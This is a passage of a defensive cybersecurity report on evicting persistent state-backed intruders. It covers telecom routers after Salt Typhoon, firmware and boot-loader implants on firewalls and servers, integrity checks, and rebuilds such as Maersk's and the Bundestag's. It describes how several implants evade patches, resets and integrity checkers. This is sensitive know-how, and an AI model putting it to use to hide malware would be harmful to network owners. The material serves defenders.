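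The estimated length of the campaign has grown. The officials said in December 2024 that it had been under way for up to two years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Eight months later the NSA and its partners published internet addresses that the intruders had used from August 2021 to June 2025, almost four years. The intruders may have spent much less time inside any one carrier. But a carrier that relied on the earlier estimate and searched its records only back to December 2022 would have missed the first 16 months of known activity.

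Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said her agency had spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks before anyone found it at the telecommunications companies. What CISA learned there helped investigators obtain evidence from servers the intruders had rented.

### Cleaning a router

Most of the agencies' instructions are for finding the intruders' changes and making the routers harder to enter again. Together, they form a six-step procedure.

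1. **Compare the configurations.** Engineers copy the configuration the router is using now and the one it will load when it restarts. They compare both with the last version that someone authorised, and explain every difference.
2. **Check the firmware.** They calculate a hash of the software file in the router's storage, which acts as a fingerprint, and compare it with the manufacturer's. They then check the copy running in memory, because an intruder can alter that copy without touching the file.
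3. **Look outside the configuration.** They list containers, stray files and any accounts on the underlying Linux system.
4. **Replace the management credentials.** These include administrators' passwords, SSH keys, SNMP passwords and the secret that each router shares with the login server.
5. **Isolate the management network.** The routers accept administrators' logins only from a separate network that customers and other carriers can't reach. They also can't start connections from it, except to a few approved servers.
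6. **Replace unsupported devices.** If a manufacturer no longer issues security updates for a router, the next flaw in it will stay open.

Adding an address to an access list doesn't change the router's software, so the firmware check can't detect it. If the software itself has been altered, the configuration check can't detect that, and the router may also display false settings. Engineers therefore need evidence from other equipment too. They can scan the router from outside to see which ports are open, and check traffic records from neighbouring devices. A login from one router to another is a useful warning sign, because engineers rarely have a reason to log in that way.

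As in an office network, defenders have to finish the first three steps before issuing new credentials, because until then the intruder can still capture them. The isolated management network then limits the damage if someone steals another password, because the thief can't use the password without also getting onto that network.

### Why carriers struggle to do it

An engineer could go through these steps on one router in a day or so. Suppose a regional carrier has 2,000 of them. Over the years its staff have made emergency repairs and forgotten to record them, so each router differs from its authorised configuration in five places. The intruder has changed three lines on each of 20 routers. The comparison produces 10,060 differences, of which 60 are the intruder's. At ten minutes each, ten engineers working full time would need about four weeks to explain them all, and other staff would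 keep making changes in the meantime. Software could shorten the work by grouping identical differences, but if the intruder had copied a common workaround, those changes would be grouped with the many legitimate ones.

This carrier is fortunate to have authorised configurations to compare with. Many companies have only automatic backups, which record whatever was on the router that night. If an intruder added an address in 2022 and a company compares today's configuration with last month's backup, the two will match. The agencies also found that the intruders may restore or alter stored configuration files to hide their changes. A trustworthy baseline has to come from somewhere the intruder couldn't write to, such as signed change requests or the original network design. Without such a record, engineers have to work out what each router should be doing and write a new configuration.

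Mergers make the cleanup much harder. Large American carriers grew by buying smaller ones, and CyberScoop's interviewees described networks that run copper telephone lines alongside the newest mobile equipment. "When a company acquires another one, they are very much acquiring the security vulnerabilities", said Laura Galante, who led the US intelligence centre for cyber threats until January 2025. The buyer also acquires routers configured by engineers who may have left years ago. When staff find an unexplained tunnel on one of these routers, it could belong to an intruder or to a hospital that will lose its connection if they delete it.

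A carrier also has trouble taking its equipment out of service. Reloading a router's software usually means restarting it. Where two routers share the load, engineers can move traffic to one while they clean the other, but a small town may depend on a single router for its internet service and emergency calls. If the regional carrier can restart ten routers a night, it will need 200 nights to reload all 2,000. For most of that time, clean routers will be connected to uncleaned ones, which conflicts with the agencies' advice to remove every foothold at the same time. Isolating the management network first is probably the best compromise, since it at least makes it harder for intruders to move from an uncleaned router to a clean one.

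Routers are only part of a telephone network. A proper search of one carrier would probably have to cover tens of thousands of computers and other devices, according to CyberScoop. Silas Cutler, a researcher at Censys, said he had too few specific traces of Salt Typhoon to hunt for the group reliably. The NSA and its partners published more traces a few months later, including fingerprints of the intruders' file-transfer programs, but those fingerprints don't reveal changed settings.

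The systems that connect calls and keep track of phones also have weaknesses. Researchers led by the University of Florida tested seven programs that run the core of a mobile network and found more than a hundred flaws. Attackers could use most of them to cut off service in an area, and a few to get into the core. Kevin Butler, one of the researchers, said that ordinary security-testing tools don't work well on these networks. Some of the software's makers never replied to the team, and one student ended up writing most of the fixes. The results suggest that few people have looked for flaws in this kind of software, but they may not apply to the equipment that the largest carriers use, because many of the programs were open-source projects.

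The intruders reached the systems that hold police wiretap requests. American carriers can clean and restrict these systems but can't remove them, because a 1994 law requires carriers to build their networks so that the authorities can intercept calls.

### The report that CISA withheld

In June 2022 CISA received a report it had commissioned from independent experts on the security of American telephone networks. The report warned of "major structural vulnerabilities", according to Gallagher, and said it was not yet widely understood how easily someone could compromise the networks from anywhere in the world. CISA kept the unclassified report from the public for four years. In 2023 it let Senator Wyden's staff read the report at its offices but would not give Congress a copy, Wyden (2025) complained in *Wyden Calls for Release of Unclassified Report on National Security Threats*. The Electronic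 Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for the report in 2025 and published it on 19 November 2026.

Much of the report concerns SS7 and Diameter, the protocols that telephone networks use to exchange instructions. When a customer travels abroad, the foreign network uses them to request call-routing details from the home network. SS7 comes from a time when only a few trusted telephone companies could send such requests, so many networks answer them with little checking. A spy who gains access to the system can request a phone's location or have its calls and messages sent elsewhere.

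Senator Wyden argues that if CISA had published the report in 2022, Congress could have imposed security standards in time to prevent the Salt Typhoon intrusions. That is possible, but the report is mainly about SS7, which two former officials told Gallagher the group did not use to enter American networks. One of them said the group had used it for some early reconnaissance. Fixing SS7 would not have patched the routers or replaced the shared passwords. Stopping Salt Typhoon would have required Congress to pass much broader rules and carriers to implement them within about two years.

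CISA's spokeswoman played down the report, telling Nextgov/FCW that it rested on vulnerabilities dating from the mid-1990s (*Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report*, 2025). Their age is little reassurance, since Salt Typhoon succeeded with a flaw that had been public for years. The report also matters for eviction because a carrier that removed every foothold from its routers could still answer a foreign spy's SS7 request for the location of a senator's phone. The spy would get some of the information that Salt Typhoon stole, and the carrier would have no intruder to evict.

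### Chinese carriers' equipment in the United States

Between 2019 and 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, denied or revoked the licences of three Chinese state-owned carriers: China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China reported in *Stranger Pings* that all three still had equipment and network connections in the country. According to the committee, the regulator could limit the services they sold but could not remove their equipment or cut their links to other networks.

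The committee had good evidence for this from subpoenaed company records, eight sworn interviews and scans of the networks. ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup* reports that China Telecom's American subsidiary kept ten active sites in seven metropolitan areas, and that the Chinese company Huawei made about a quarter of its transmission hardware. The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks* reports that a witness described China Mobile's American arm as "basically a sales team", but the committee counted 143 active network assets in US facilities.

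The evidence that this equipment helped Salt Typhoon is much thinner, and comes from public records of internet routes. Each network tells its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the resulting route lists the networks that traffic would cross. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the committee examined records for 58 groups of addresses from 22 to 25 September 2024, around the time the campaign became public. China Mobile International's network appeared at least 192 times in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon had used.

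The committee called this evidence "not definitive" and did not allege that China Mobile's American staff knew of the campaign or took part. It argued that the leftover links could have helped keep the intruders' servers reachable. Outside experts and Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, verified parts of the analysis.

China's embassy replied that the United States "overstretches" the idea of national security. Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a Beijing think tank, gave a fuller rebuttal to the state-owned Global Times. Li said that nobody had demonstrated a causal link and that, according to published analyses, the intruders entered through known flaws and stolen accounts, then moved through the carriers' own tunnels. Chen (2026), in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*, also quotes Li as saying that the report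 lacked routing records and that the Chinese companies did not have a full opportunity to respond.

Li is right about the causal link, and the description of the break-ins largely matches the one American agencies gave. The complaint about routing records is wrong, because the committee used them. The committee also gave the companies a chance to respond by asking for their documents and interviewing their staff. Chen's article still called the report "upcoming" the day after its release and relied on Bloomberg's advance account, so Li may not have read the report.

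The 192 appearances mean little without a comparison, because China Mobile International carries traffic for many other networks and so will appear in routes to many harmless servers. Suppose it is on 5% of the routes to ordinary servers in the same data centres. If it is also on 5% of the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, we learn nothing about the campaign from the records. A figure of 50% would suggest that the intruders, or the companies they rented servers from, had some reason to prefer it. Even then, a route shows only where traffic could have gone. Investigators would need records of the traffic itself to show that stolen data took that route, and the committee found that China Telecom's subsidiary, for one, keeps no such records of its own.

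On this evidence, removing the Chinese carriers' equipment would not have evicted Salt Typhoon. The footholds were in American companies' routers, and if one network stops carrying traffic to a server, the traffic can usually take another route. The committee has a stronger case about future intrusions, because Salt Typhoon's operators have used links between carriers to get from one company to another, and a carrier controlled by the Chinese state would be a convenient place to start. American carriers could reduce that risk by restricting their links to such a carrier, as they would with any compromised neighbouring network.

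USTelecom, a trade group whose members include AT&T and Verizon, opposed a proposal to end the Chinese carriers' right to connect to American networks. The committee also wants Congress to pay for removing some of the equipment. Marc Rogers, a telecommunications security specialist who agreed with much of the report, told reporters that a larger replacement programme was unrealistic and compared it to "bulldozing an entire city and building a new one".

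## When patching, resetting and wiping do not work

An engineer can delete a rogue line from a router's settings if the router's software is intact. If an intruder has altered that software, the router may display clean settings and report a successful update while still letting the intruder in. The defender then has to replace the altered software, but patching, resetting or wiping the router may not remove it.

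### The layers of a machine

The pump maker's firewall has several layers, listed here from top to bottom:

1. settings, such as accounts, rules and keys
2. applications, such as the program that lets staff log in from home
3. the operating system, which runs the applications and controls the disk and memory
4. the boot loader and boot firmware, which start the operating system when the power comes on
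5. separate controllers, which are small computers inside the machine that run firmware of their own

The lower layers start the higher ones and can alter them as they load. An intruder in the boot firmware can therefore put malware back into an operating system that staff have just reinstalled.

*RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an implant in Cisco firewalls that survived software upgrades. The intruders altered the boot loader. Each time the firewall started, the altered loader changed the core of the operating system in memory, which then changed Cisco's main firewall program. An upgrade replaced this software but left the altered loader in place, so the next restart changed the new software too. The intruders could load more malware into memory by sending the firewall a web request containing codes unique to that victim. That malware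 could record administrators' commands, let the intruders' own devices skip the login check, and suppress log messages that might expose them.

Manufacturers often call all the software on an appliance "firmware". A "firmware upgrade" may therefore leave the boot firmware untouched.

### A patch closes the way in

In April 2025 Fortinet disclosed that intruders had kept access to its FortiGate firewalls after customers patched them. According to *Multiple FortiGate devices compromised with a persistent read-only access* (Mankowski, 2025), they seem to have got in through three known flaws in the remote-access feature. They then left a symbolic link, a shortcut that makes files in one place available in another. The patches fixed the flaws but left the link, so the intruders could still read files on the device. They could not change anything this way, but a firewall's files can include its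 settings, with passwords and keys.

Fortinet's fix was another upgrade, to versions that delete the link. BeyondMachines' *Fortinet reports hacker technique for Persistent Access to FortiGate Devices after patching* also advises customers to treat all their settings as potentially compromised.

CISA now tells federal agencies to look for intruders when they patch some flaws. In September 2026, Cisco Talos' *Active exploitation of Cisco Secure Firewall Management Center vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting two flaws in the platform that manages Cisco's firewalls. One lets an outsider take full control without logging in. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-20079* (2026), CISA gave agencies three days to act and told them to follow its requirements for both patching and forensic checks. The flaw had been public for six months, so a patch installed that week could have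 come long after a break-in.

Sophos' *“Eye” spy* reports that attackers have put an upgraded version of the Cyclops Blink malware on these platforms. In 2022, British and American agencies found that the original could survive updates to WatchGuard firewalls.

### A factory reset relies on the device

A factory reset restores a device from a copy of its software stored on the device. If an intruder has altered that copy, or the program that carries out the reset, the reset may also restore the intruder's foothold.

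Ivanti's remote-access appliances showed how hard it is to rule out a surviving intruder. In early 2024, intruders were exploiting several flaws in them. Ivanti shipped fixes in February and told customers to factory-reset the appliances to remove anyone already inside, according to iTnews' *Ivanti follows CISA discovery with new protection tool*. Ivanti also offered an integrity checker, which compares an appliance's files with a list of expected files.

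CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* (29 February 2024) reported that Ivanti's integrity checker had missed compromises in several investigations. SC Media's *CISA warns of root persistence in hacked Ivanti devices* reports that intruders overwrote files, changed their dates and remounted part of the disk so that the appliance looked clean. CISA also found in its own lab that an intruder might keep full control of an appliance after a factory reset.

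Ivanti replied that the laboratory technique would not work on a live appliance and that an intruder who tried it remotely would lose the connection. It also said it knew of no case in which an intruder had survived a reset. CISA had shown only that the technique might be possible, but the lack of known cases is weak reassurance because the checker meant to find them had already failed. Ivanti improved the checker so that customers could take a readable snapshot of the appliance's files and examine it. It also told customers with virtual appliances they had not yet reset to install a new build instead, which avoids relying on the old copy.

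Intruders went further in the next wave of attacks, using malware that Mandiant described in January 2025. It blocked Ivanti upgrades while showing the administrator a fake progress bar. Another tool recalculated the integrity checker's list of hashes so that altered files would pass. In March CISA advised a factory reset for the highest confidence that a device was clean, and for cloud and virtual appliances it advised doing the reset with a clean image from outside the device.

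Even a perfect reset would not have been enough for some victims. CISA told them to assume that the intruders had copied the passwords stored on the appliances. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* reports that in some cases the intruders had then taken over the whole Windows network.

### Barracuda: replace the device

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is an appliance that scans incoming mail. From October 2022, a group that Mandiant links to China sent emails with malicious attachments to these appliances. The attachments exploited a flaw in the scanning program, so nobody had to open them for the attack to work.

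*Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes how intruders resisted Barracuda's attempt to remove them. The company discovered them on 19 May 2023 and began releasing fixes on 21 May. Within a day or so, the intruders were altering their malware to defeat the clean-up. Between 22 and 24 May they intensively targeted victims in at least 16 countries, and changed seven components of their main backdoor. On 6 June Barracuda again advised customers to isolate and replace every compromised appliance immediately.

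The intruders had prepared for that too. TechTarget quotes Mandiant's later finding that they rushed a backdoor called Depthcharge to selected victims after Barracuda announced the replacements. SecurityWeek reports that roughly 5% of all appliances were compromised, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that Mandiant found Depthcharge on about 2.6% of those. For every 10,000 appliances, about 500 were compromised and about 13 had Depthcharge.

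Rapid7 (2023) inferred from the advice that the malware sat too low in the machine for wiping to remove it. That was a reasonable guess, but the malware Larsen and colleagues describe was in the applications and operating system. A simpler explanation is that the intruders were changing their tools faster than Barracuda could write fixes, and customers could not easily inspect a closed appliance. Replacing all 500 would have been more certain than trying to identify the 13.

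Replacing an appliance does not invalidate what the intruders copied from it, which in some cases included the customer's own security certificates. Loading the old settings onto the new appliance may also restore a foothold.

### Cisco: two implants in one campaign

In May 2025 government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate break-ins at government organisations that used older firewalls in its ASA 5500-X series. The software versions that NCSC analysed were fully patched at the time, but the intruders had used flaws that Cisco did not yet know about. On some devices they had also altered the boot software with an implant, which NCSC calls RayInitiator, to keep their access through restarts and upgrades.

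SC Media had already reported years earlier that intruders with valid administrator passwords were installing malicious boot firmware on Cisco equipment through the company's normal upgrade process.

Cisco released fixes on 25 September 2025. On the affected models, the new software checks the boot firmware when it starts, removes the known implant and logs the removal. Cisco (2025) advised customers to install the upgrade, then reset the firewall to factory settings and reconfigure it from scratch with new passwords, certificates and keys. The reset follows the upgrade, so the device restores itself using the software Cisco has just supplied.

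CISA's emergency directive *ED 25-03*, issued the same day, went further and required agencies to disconnect the oldest models permanently by 30 September, even if a check found nothing, unless they could show that a critical task depended on them. If the check found an intruder, they had to disconnect the device from the network but leave it switched on to preserve its memory.

In April 2026 CISA announced that it had found another implant, FIRESTARTER, on a federal agency's newer Firepower device. Newer models with Secure Boot, which checks the boot software before running it, had reassured both Cisco and CISA, and Cisco had seen no successful attack on them. CyberScoop reports that the intruders planted FIRESTARTER before the September patches and used it to return in March 2026. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, CISA concluded that patching "did not necessarily remove an existing threat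 actor".

FIRESTARTER used the firewall's own orderly restart. Cisco Talos explains the steps:

1. While the firewall is running, the implant is in memory and leaves no copy of its program in the usual place on the disk.
2. When an administrator restarts the firewall, the implant saves itself in a file named like a log and adds itself to the list of programs to run at start-up.
3. The firewall starts and runs the implant from that list.
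4. The implant inserts itself into the main firewall program, restores the original list and deletes its files.

An investigator who examines only the disk between restarts may therefore find nothing. The ordinary restart and shutdown commands trigger the implant to save itself to disk. Pulling out the power cord removes the implant because it cuts the power without triggering that save.

Official advice differed on whether to unplug firewalls. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, ordered providers to patch their firewalls and then physically unplug them. The order covered devices that showed no sign of compromise, and unplugging them was a quick precaution. Cisco (2026) called unplugging a stopgap that could corrupt the disk and strongly recommended reimaging, which means replacing all the device's software with a copy from the manufacturer. A defender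 who suspects an intruder should save the memory first, then reimage. Cisco also warned that the process name it had published as a warning sign might change, so its absence doesn't prove that a firewall is clean.

### Wiping an ordinary computer

When the pump maker reinstalls Windows on a laptop, it erases the disk but not the boot firmware, which is on a separate chip on the motherboard.

In 2018 the security company ESET reported the first firmware implant of this kind found in a real attack. It called the implant LoJax and attributed it to a Russian state group. Each time the computer started, the firmware put a small program back into Windows that could download more malware. Replacing the disk would not have stopped this. ESET advised victims to rewrite the chip with clean firmware or, if they could not, to replace the motherboard.

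Such implants are hard to build because firmware varies between models, and a mistake can stop the computer from starting. An intruder who has a working password has little need for an implant. For most of the pump maker's laptops, wiping the disk and updating the firmware would probably be enough. The few laptops its administrators use are worth checking more closely.

### Server management controllers

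Many servers contain a second computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor, memory, firmware and passwords, and often its own network socket. It runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server itself is off. Administrators use it to remotely switch the server on, watch its screen and install an operating system.

An intruder who has taken over the controller can do the same. Suppose the pump maker wipes its file server on Saturday but overlooks the controller. On Sunday night the intruder restarts the server through the controller, loads a different operating system from a remote disk image and uses it to alter the new Windows installation. Security software in Windows would not detect this because Windows would not be running.

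In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's controller software, which several server makers use. Anyone who could reach the controller over the network could take it over without a password. In June CISA listed the flaw as exploited but did not publish details of the attacks. In September another company, Binarly, showed that someone with administrator rights on certain Supermicro controllers could install altered firmware that still passed the signature check. Supermicro had tried to fix a similar flaw that January.

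Staff should therefore clean the controller before reinstalling the server. They rewrite its firmware, change its passwords and connect it only to an isolated management network. If an intruder had full control of the controller, staff should not rely on it to rewrite its own firmware, because altered firmware can report a successful update without installing it. This work is manageable for one file server but much harder for the thousands of servers in an AI computing cluster.

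### What each defence proves

With signed firmware, the manufacturer signs each version with a secret key, and the device refuses anything else. A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key approved those exact bytes, but not that the software is harmless or up to date. The doctored Orion update carried SolarWinds' genuine signature. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so a device will accept it unless it is designed to reject older versions. Customers have to trust the manufacturer to protect its key, build its software on clean machines and program the signature check correctly. Binarly found a case where the check was programmed incorrectly.

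Software that checks other software can itself be altered, so the checks need to start from a hardware root of trust, a key or small program built into a chip so that nobody can change it later. It checks the first piece of boot software, which checks the next. The older Cisco firewalls had no root of trust, and Cisco saw altered boot firmware only on models without one. But FIRESTARTER changed a list used later in start-up, apparently beyond the part that Secure Boot checked. Customers depend on the manufacturer to have extended the checks far enough. If the program built into the chip has a flaw, it can't be patched, because nobody can change it.

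Remote attestation lets a second computer check what a machine loaded. As the machine starts, each program calculates a hash of the next one and sends it to a security chip before running it. The chip combines each hash with the value it already holds:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next program))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two values. Changing one byte of any program changes the final value, and later software cannot set it back without restarting the machine. The checking computer sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the final value so that an intruder cannot replay an old, clean answer. The checking computer then compares the final value with the one it expects.

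A match proves which programs the machine loaded at start-up, but it does not reveal malware that entered memory later or changes to settings that the hashes did not cover. If the hashes had covered the start-up list on Cisco's firewalls, attestation could have exposed FIRESTARTER during the restart, when the altered list was still in place. The customer still has to trust the first program to hash the next one correctly, the chip's maker to have kept its signing key secret, and the manufacturer to have supplied the right expected values.

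In external reflashing, a technician connects a device directly to the firmware chip, reads its contents and writes a clean copy. Because this doesn't rely on the machine's own software, it gives stronger evidence about that chip than any check the machine runs on itself. But a server has many chips, and the technician has to know about each one and get trustworthy firmware for it from the manufacturer.

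Replacing the machine removes every layer, including any that nobody thought to check. The owner then has to trust the new machine's manufacturer and everyone who handled it before it arrived. Replacement is often the cheapest choice for a small company, because a day of a specialist's time can cost more than a firewall. It works only if staff set up the new machine from scratch and patch it before they connect it to the internet.

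The table lists the minimum action needed to remove each kind of foothold, assuming staff have already saved the evidence and closed the original way in.

| Foothold | Least action that removes it |
|---|---|
| Rogue account or altered setting | Delete it or restore the authorised setting |
| Copied password, certificate or key | Replace it and make every service reject the old one |
| Malware only in memory | Cut the power |
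| Leftover link on a Fortinet firewall | Upgrade to a version that deletes it |
| FIRESTARTER on a Cisco firewall | Pull out the power cord, though Cisco recommends reimaging instead because a power cut can corrupt the disk |
| Other altered software on an appliance | Reimage from the manufacturer's copy |
| Malware on a computer's disk | Wipe the disk and reinstall from clean media |
| Altered boot firmware | Install a manufacturer's fix that removes the known implant; otherwise reflash the chip externally or replace the board |
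| Altered server management controller | Reflash it externally or replace the board, then reinstall the server |
| Suspected implant in a device nobody can inspect | Replace the device and set it up from scratch |

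## Rebuilding from scratch: what it costs and what it teaches

A company that distrusts one firewall can replace it cheaply. If it distrusts the whole network, it can build a new one and abandon the old. The pump maker would then have to make sure that nothing it moves to the new network contains a foothold, but it would no longer have to find every foothold in the old one, because a foothold on an abandoned machine is useless to the intruder.

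This is easier, mainly because the company decides what to carry across and can count it. In the earlier example, a team with a 95% chance of removing each of 20 footholds had only a 36% chance of removing them all, and in practice it wouldn't know there were 20. Suppose the pump maker rebuilds and brings across only five things, such as its drawings and customer records. If each has a 99% chance of being clean, the chance that all five are is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If staff bring 50 things across with the same care, the chance drops to 61%. So a rebuild is worth its cost only if the company leaves most of the old network behind.

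The best-known rebuilds followed attacks that destroyed computers, and they are a poor guide to removing a spy.

### After destruction: Aramco and Maersk

On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon began wiping Windows computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. US officials blamed Iran but offered no specific evidence, according to *Shamoon (2012)*, a case summary by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. The fullest account of the recovery is CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), which relies on Chris Kubecka, a consultant Aramco hired afterwards to help secure its offices abroad.

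Kubecka said technicians pulled the cables out of servers around the world to stop the malware spreading. Oil production, which was automated, continued, but staff had to write reports on typewriters and fax contracts one page at a time. The company stopped selling oil to domestic tank trucks, and after 17 days began giving it away to keep supplies moving. To replace the wiped disks, it sent representatives to factories in Southeast Asia, where they bought 50,000 hard drives.

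Kubecka put the damage at 35,000 computers and said the system came back online after five months. Aramco put it at 30,000 workstations and said its main internal services were back in ten days, as Leyden (2012) reported in *Hack on Saudi Aramco hit 30,000 workstations, oil firm admits*. Both could be right about the timing, since a company can restart its main services long before it has replaced every computer and secured the network. Aramco did not respond when CNNMoney asked it to confirm Kubecka's account.

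The Danish shipping company Maersk had a similar problem in June 2017, when it became one of many victims of NotPetya, which Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) describes as an escaped Russian cyberweapon. Computer Weekly reports that the malware destroyed 49,000 of Maersk's laptops and about 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology, chose to rebuild the Windows systems instead of trying to clean them. He later estimated that this saved eight to ten days, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

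A missing backup nearly stopped Maersk's rebuild after NotPetya, according to Andy Greenberg's account in Wired, excerpted in TimeMachineGo's *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018). Staff found backups of almost every server, between three and seven days old, but none of the 150 or so domain controllers that ran Active Directory. Maersk had set the controllers to copy one another, which protected against one of them failing but not against malware hitting them all.

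One had survived. Greenberg places it in Ghana, where the internet connection was too slow to send the data to Britain and no staff member had a British visa. An employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague, who carried it to London. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Banks instead says that the server was in Lagos, a 48-hour power cut had kept it offline during the attack, and the company jet collected the drive. Either way, Maersk recovered its directory by luck. Banks said the surviving copy saved up to four weeks.

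Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at the World Economic Forum in early 2018 that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He said such a project would normally take six months.

Accounts of the work suggest that it took longer than ten days. According to a timeline from Banks, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, Maersk designed a new Windows installation in the first three days. From the fourth day to the ninth, it rebuilt Active Directory and 2,000 laptops, or about 330 laptops a day. Installing 45,000 PCs in ten days would have required 4,500 a day. Deloitte, which helped with the work, says in its *UK Impact Report* that rebuilding the core systems took five weeks and included more than 60,000 laptop builds. Maersk therefore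 probably took ten days to get its most important systems running, and many employees must have waited longer for a computer.

Even five weeks was fast. Few companies could match it, because Banks had a technology team of 2,000 plus 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM.

### After espionage: the German parliament

In spring 2015, intruders were reading mail in the Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, without breaking anything. Investigators suspected a Russian group called Sofacy. According to *The State of IT Security in Germany 2015* (BSI, 2015), a report by the country's information-security agency, the intruders had compromised central systems, installed a backdoor on some machines and recorded what people typed. They had also stolen the login of an account used to install software on other computers. The intruders also had many administrators' passwords for Active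 Directory, according to *Bundestagshack* (Werner, 2016), a summary of leaked committee papers.

Parliament's IT staff noticed unusual connections on 8 May and replaced the suspicious computers without examining them. As a result, the stolen passwords still worked and the staff lost a chance to learn what the intruders had done. The intruders' last known activity was on 27 May.

In June 2015 the German parliament's president, Norbert Lammert, rejected reports that all 20,000 of its computers would have to be replaced. Replacing them would have cost millions of euros and taken several months, according to DW's *Bundestag counting cost of cyberattack* (2015). The parliament decided to keep its hardware and rebuild parts of the network. On 24 June a spokeswoman said that nobody had stolen data since 20 May, but that this "still doesn't mean an 'all-clear'" (Agbonlahor, *German Bundestag to rebuild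 IT systems as cyber attack continues*, 2015).

The Bundestag shut down its network for the rebuild at 5 p.m. on Thursday 20 August, according to DW's *Bundestag IT system shut down* (2015). CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2015), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team, listed it as back online on Monday. The shutdown lasted only four days, but it began 15 weeks after staff had noticed the odd connections. Members had only limited use of the network for much of those 15 weeks.

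Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the news agency dpa that maintenance would not be enough and called for a complete overhaul, according to DW. A partial rebuild can work if investigators know which parts the intruder reached. Here they had little evidence of that, because BSI found that the network's logs went back seven days at most, too short a time to analyse the first infection. BSI suspected that it happened on 30 April, while dpa dated the start of the attack to December or January. The date mattered because a backup from early April would have been clean if BSI was right, but any backup made that year could have contained the intruders' tools if the attack began when dpa reported.

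### Why Maersk's speed doesn't apply to spies

After a destructive attack, staff can see which computers no longer work and usually know to within hours when the damage happened. They want to resume work, and yesterday's backup is normally the best place to start. After espionage, every computer still works, and nobody may know when the intruder arrived. The organisation is trying to restore trust in its systems, and restoring a backup can let the intruder back in if it was made after the intrusion began.

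Maersk's ten-day rebuild is no evidence that a company can remove a spy in ten days. Maersk built its new network from a copy of its Active Directory on the hard drive that Banks called the "yeast to rebuild the network". If spies had been in Active Directory for a year before the attack, that copy would have held every account they had created and the krbtgt key they could use to forge logins. They would have had access to the entire new network within days.

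Some destructive attacks need the same caution, because intruders may spend months on a network before they wipe it. Kubecka (2015), in *How to Implement IT Security after a Cyber Meltdown*, lists an Aramco computer that the attackers had used as a relay. A company that restores last week's backup after such an attack may also give the attackers back their access.

The pump maker's backups have this problem. Like the 90-day logs in the earlier example, they go back only to 11 April, after the March break-in, so every backup may contain a foothold. If the company had kept a backup from February, that copy would be free of this intruder but would lack five months of drawings.

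The company can reinstall programs from their manufacturers, write new settings and take only the drawings and records from July's backup, so it doesn't have to restore everything from a single date. Staff then have far less to inspect, since most footholds are in programs, accounts and settings. This doesn't protect against altered data. If the intruder changed a measurement in a drawing in May, July's backup contains the change, and staff would have to compare the drawing with an older or printed copy.

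The backup server needs rebuilding before anyone restores from it. It can usually read and overwrite files on every other machine, so an intruder who controls it can add malware to whatever it restores. Staff also need a separate copy of the index that lists its backups. Maersk had usable backups of some systems, but the index was on an infected server.

### Sony's white network

The film studio Sony Pictures had to recover from both theft and destruction. The attackers were inside its network by September 2014 and copied terabytes of data over the following months (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021, *The Hacking of Sony Pictures*). On 24 November they set off malware that erased 3,262 of the studio's 6,797 personal computers and 837 of its 1,555 servers (Fortune, 2015). The FBI blamed North Korea, although some outside experts were unconvinced.

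About half of Sony's computers had survived, but the studio had little reason to trust them. The attackers had the credentials of a senior IT employee, which gave them access to the entire network. Sony therefore built what it called a white network, completely separate from the old black one (Elkind, 2015, *Sony Pictures*). At first, it tightly restricted the new network's internet access. Administrators could reach only the systems they needed for their jobs, and employees could install only approved programs.

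Sony Pictures staff had no company computers for at least a week after the attack. The network was still down more than six weeks after it, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Sony Pictures CEO had no playbook for hack on studio*. Steinberg and colleagues wrote that rebuilding the national network took over two months, and Elkind reported that Sony expected the whole programme to take a year.

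### A staged rebuild, step by step

The pump maker could use the same approach on a small scale.

1. **Build a new identity system.** The IT manager buys two new laptops, downloads Windows from Microsoft over a connection outside the company, and uses the laptops to set up a new Active Directory. It takes nothing from the old one and doesn't accept its logins. The manager creates the staff accounts from the payroll list, so the intruder's extra account has no counterpart.
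2. **Set up a clean administrative network.** Only the two new laptops connect to it, and the new servers accept administrators' logins from nowhere else. The manager never uses these laptops for email or the web.
3. **Reinstall systems from trusted sources.** Staff use the manufacturers' installers and check their signatures. They don't use the company's own standard Windows image, because the intruder could have altered it. If they reuse old machines, they also have to consider the firmware.
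4. **Inspect data on the way across.** Staff copy files from the old network to a computer that belongs to neither network, check them there and then move them to the new one. Nobody can log in from one network to the other.
5. **Retire the old network.** On a fixed date staff disconnect it and store the disks as evidence. They also cancel any access that outsiders still grant to it, such as a supplier's login or an old certificate.

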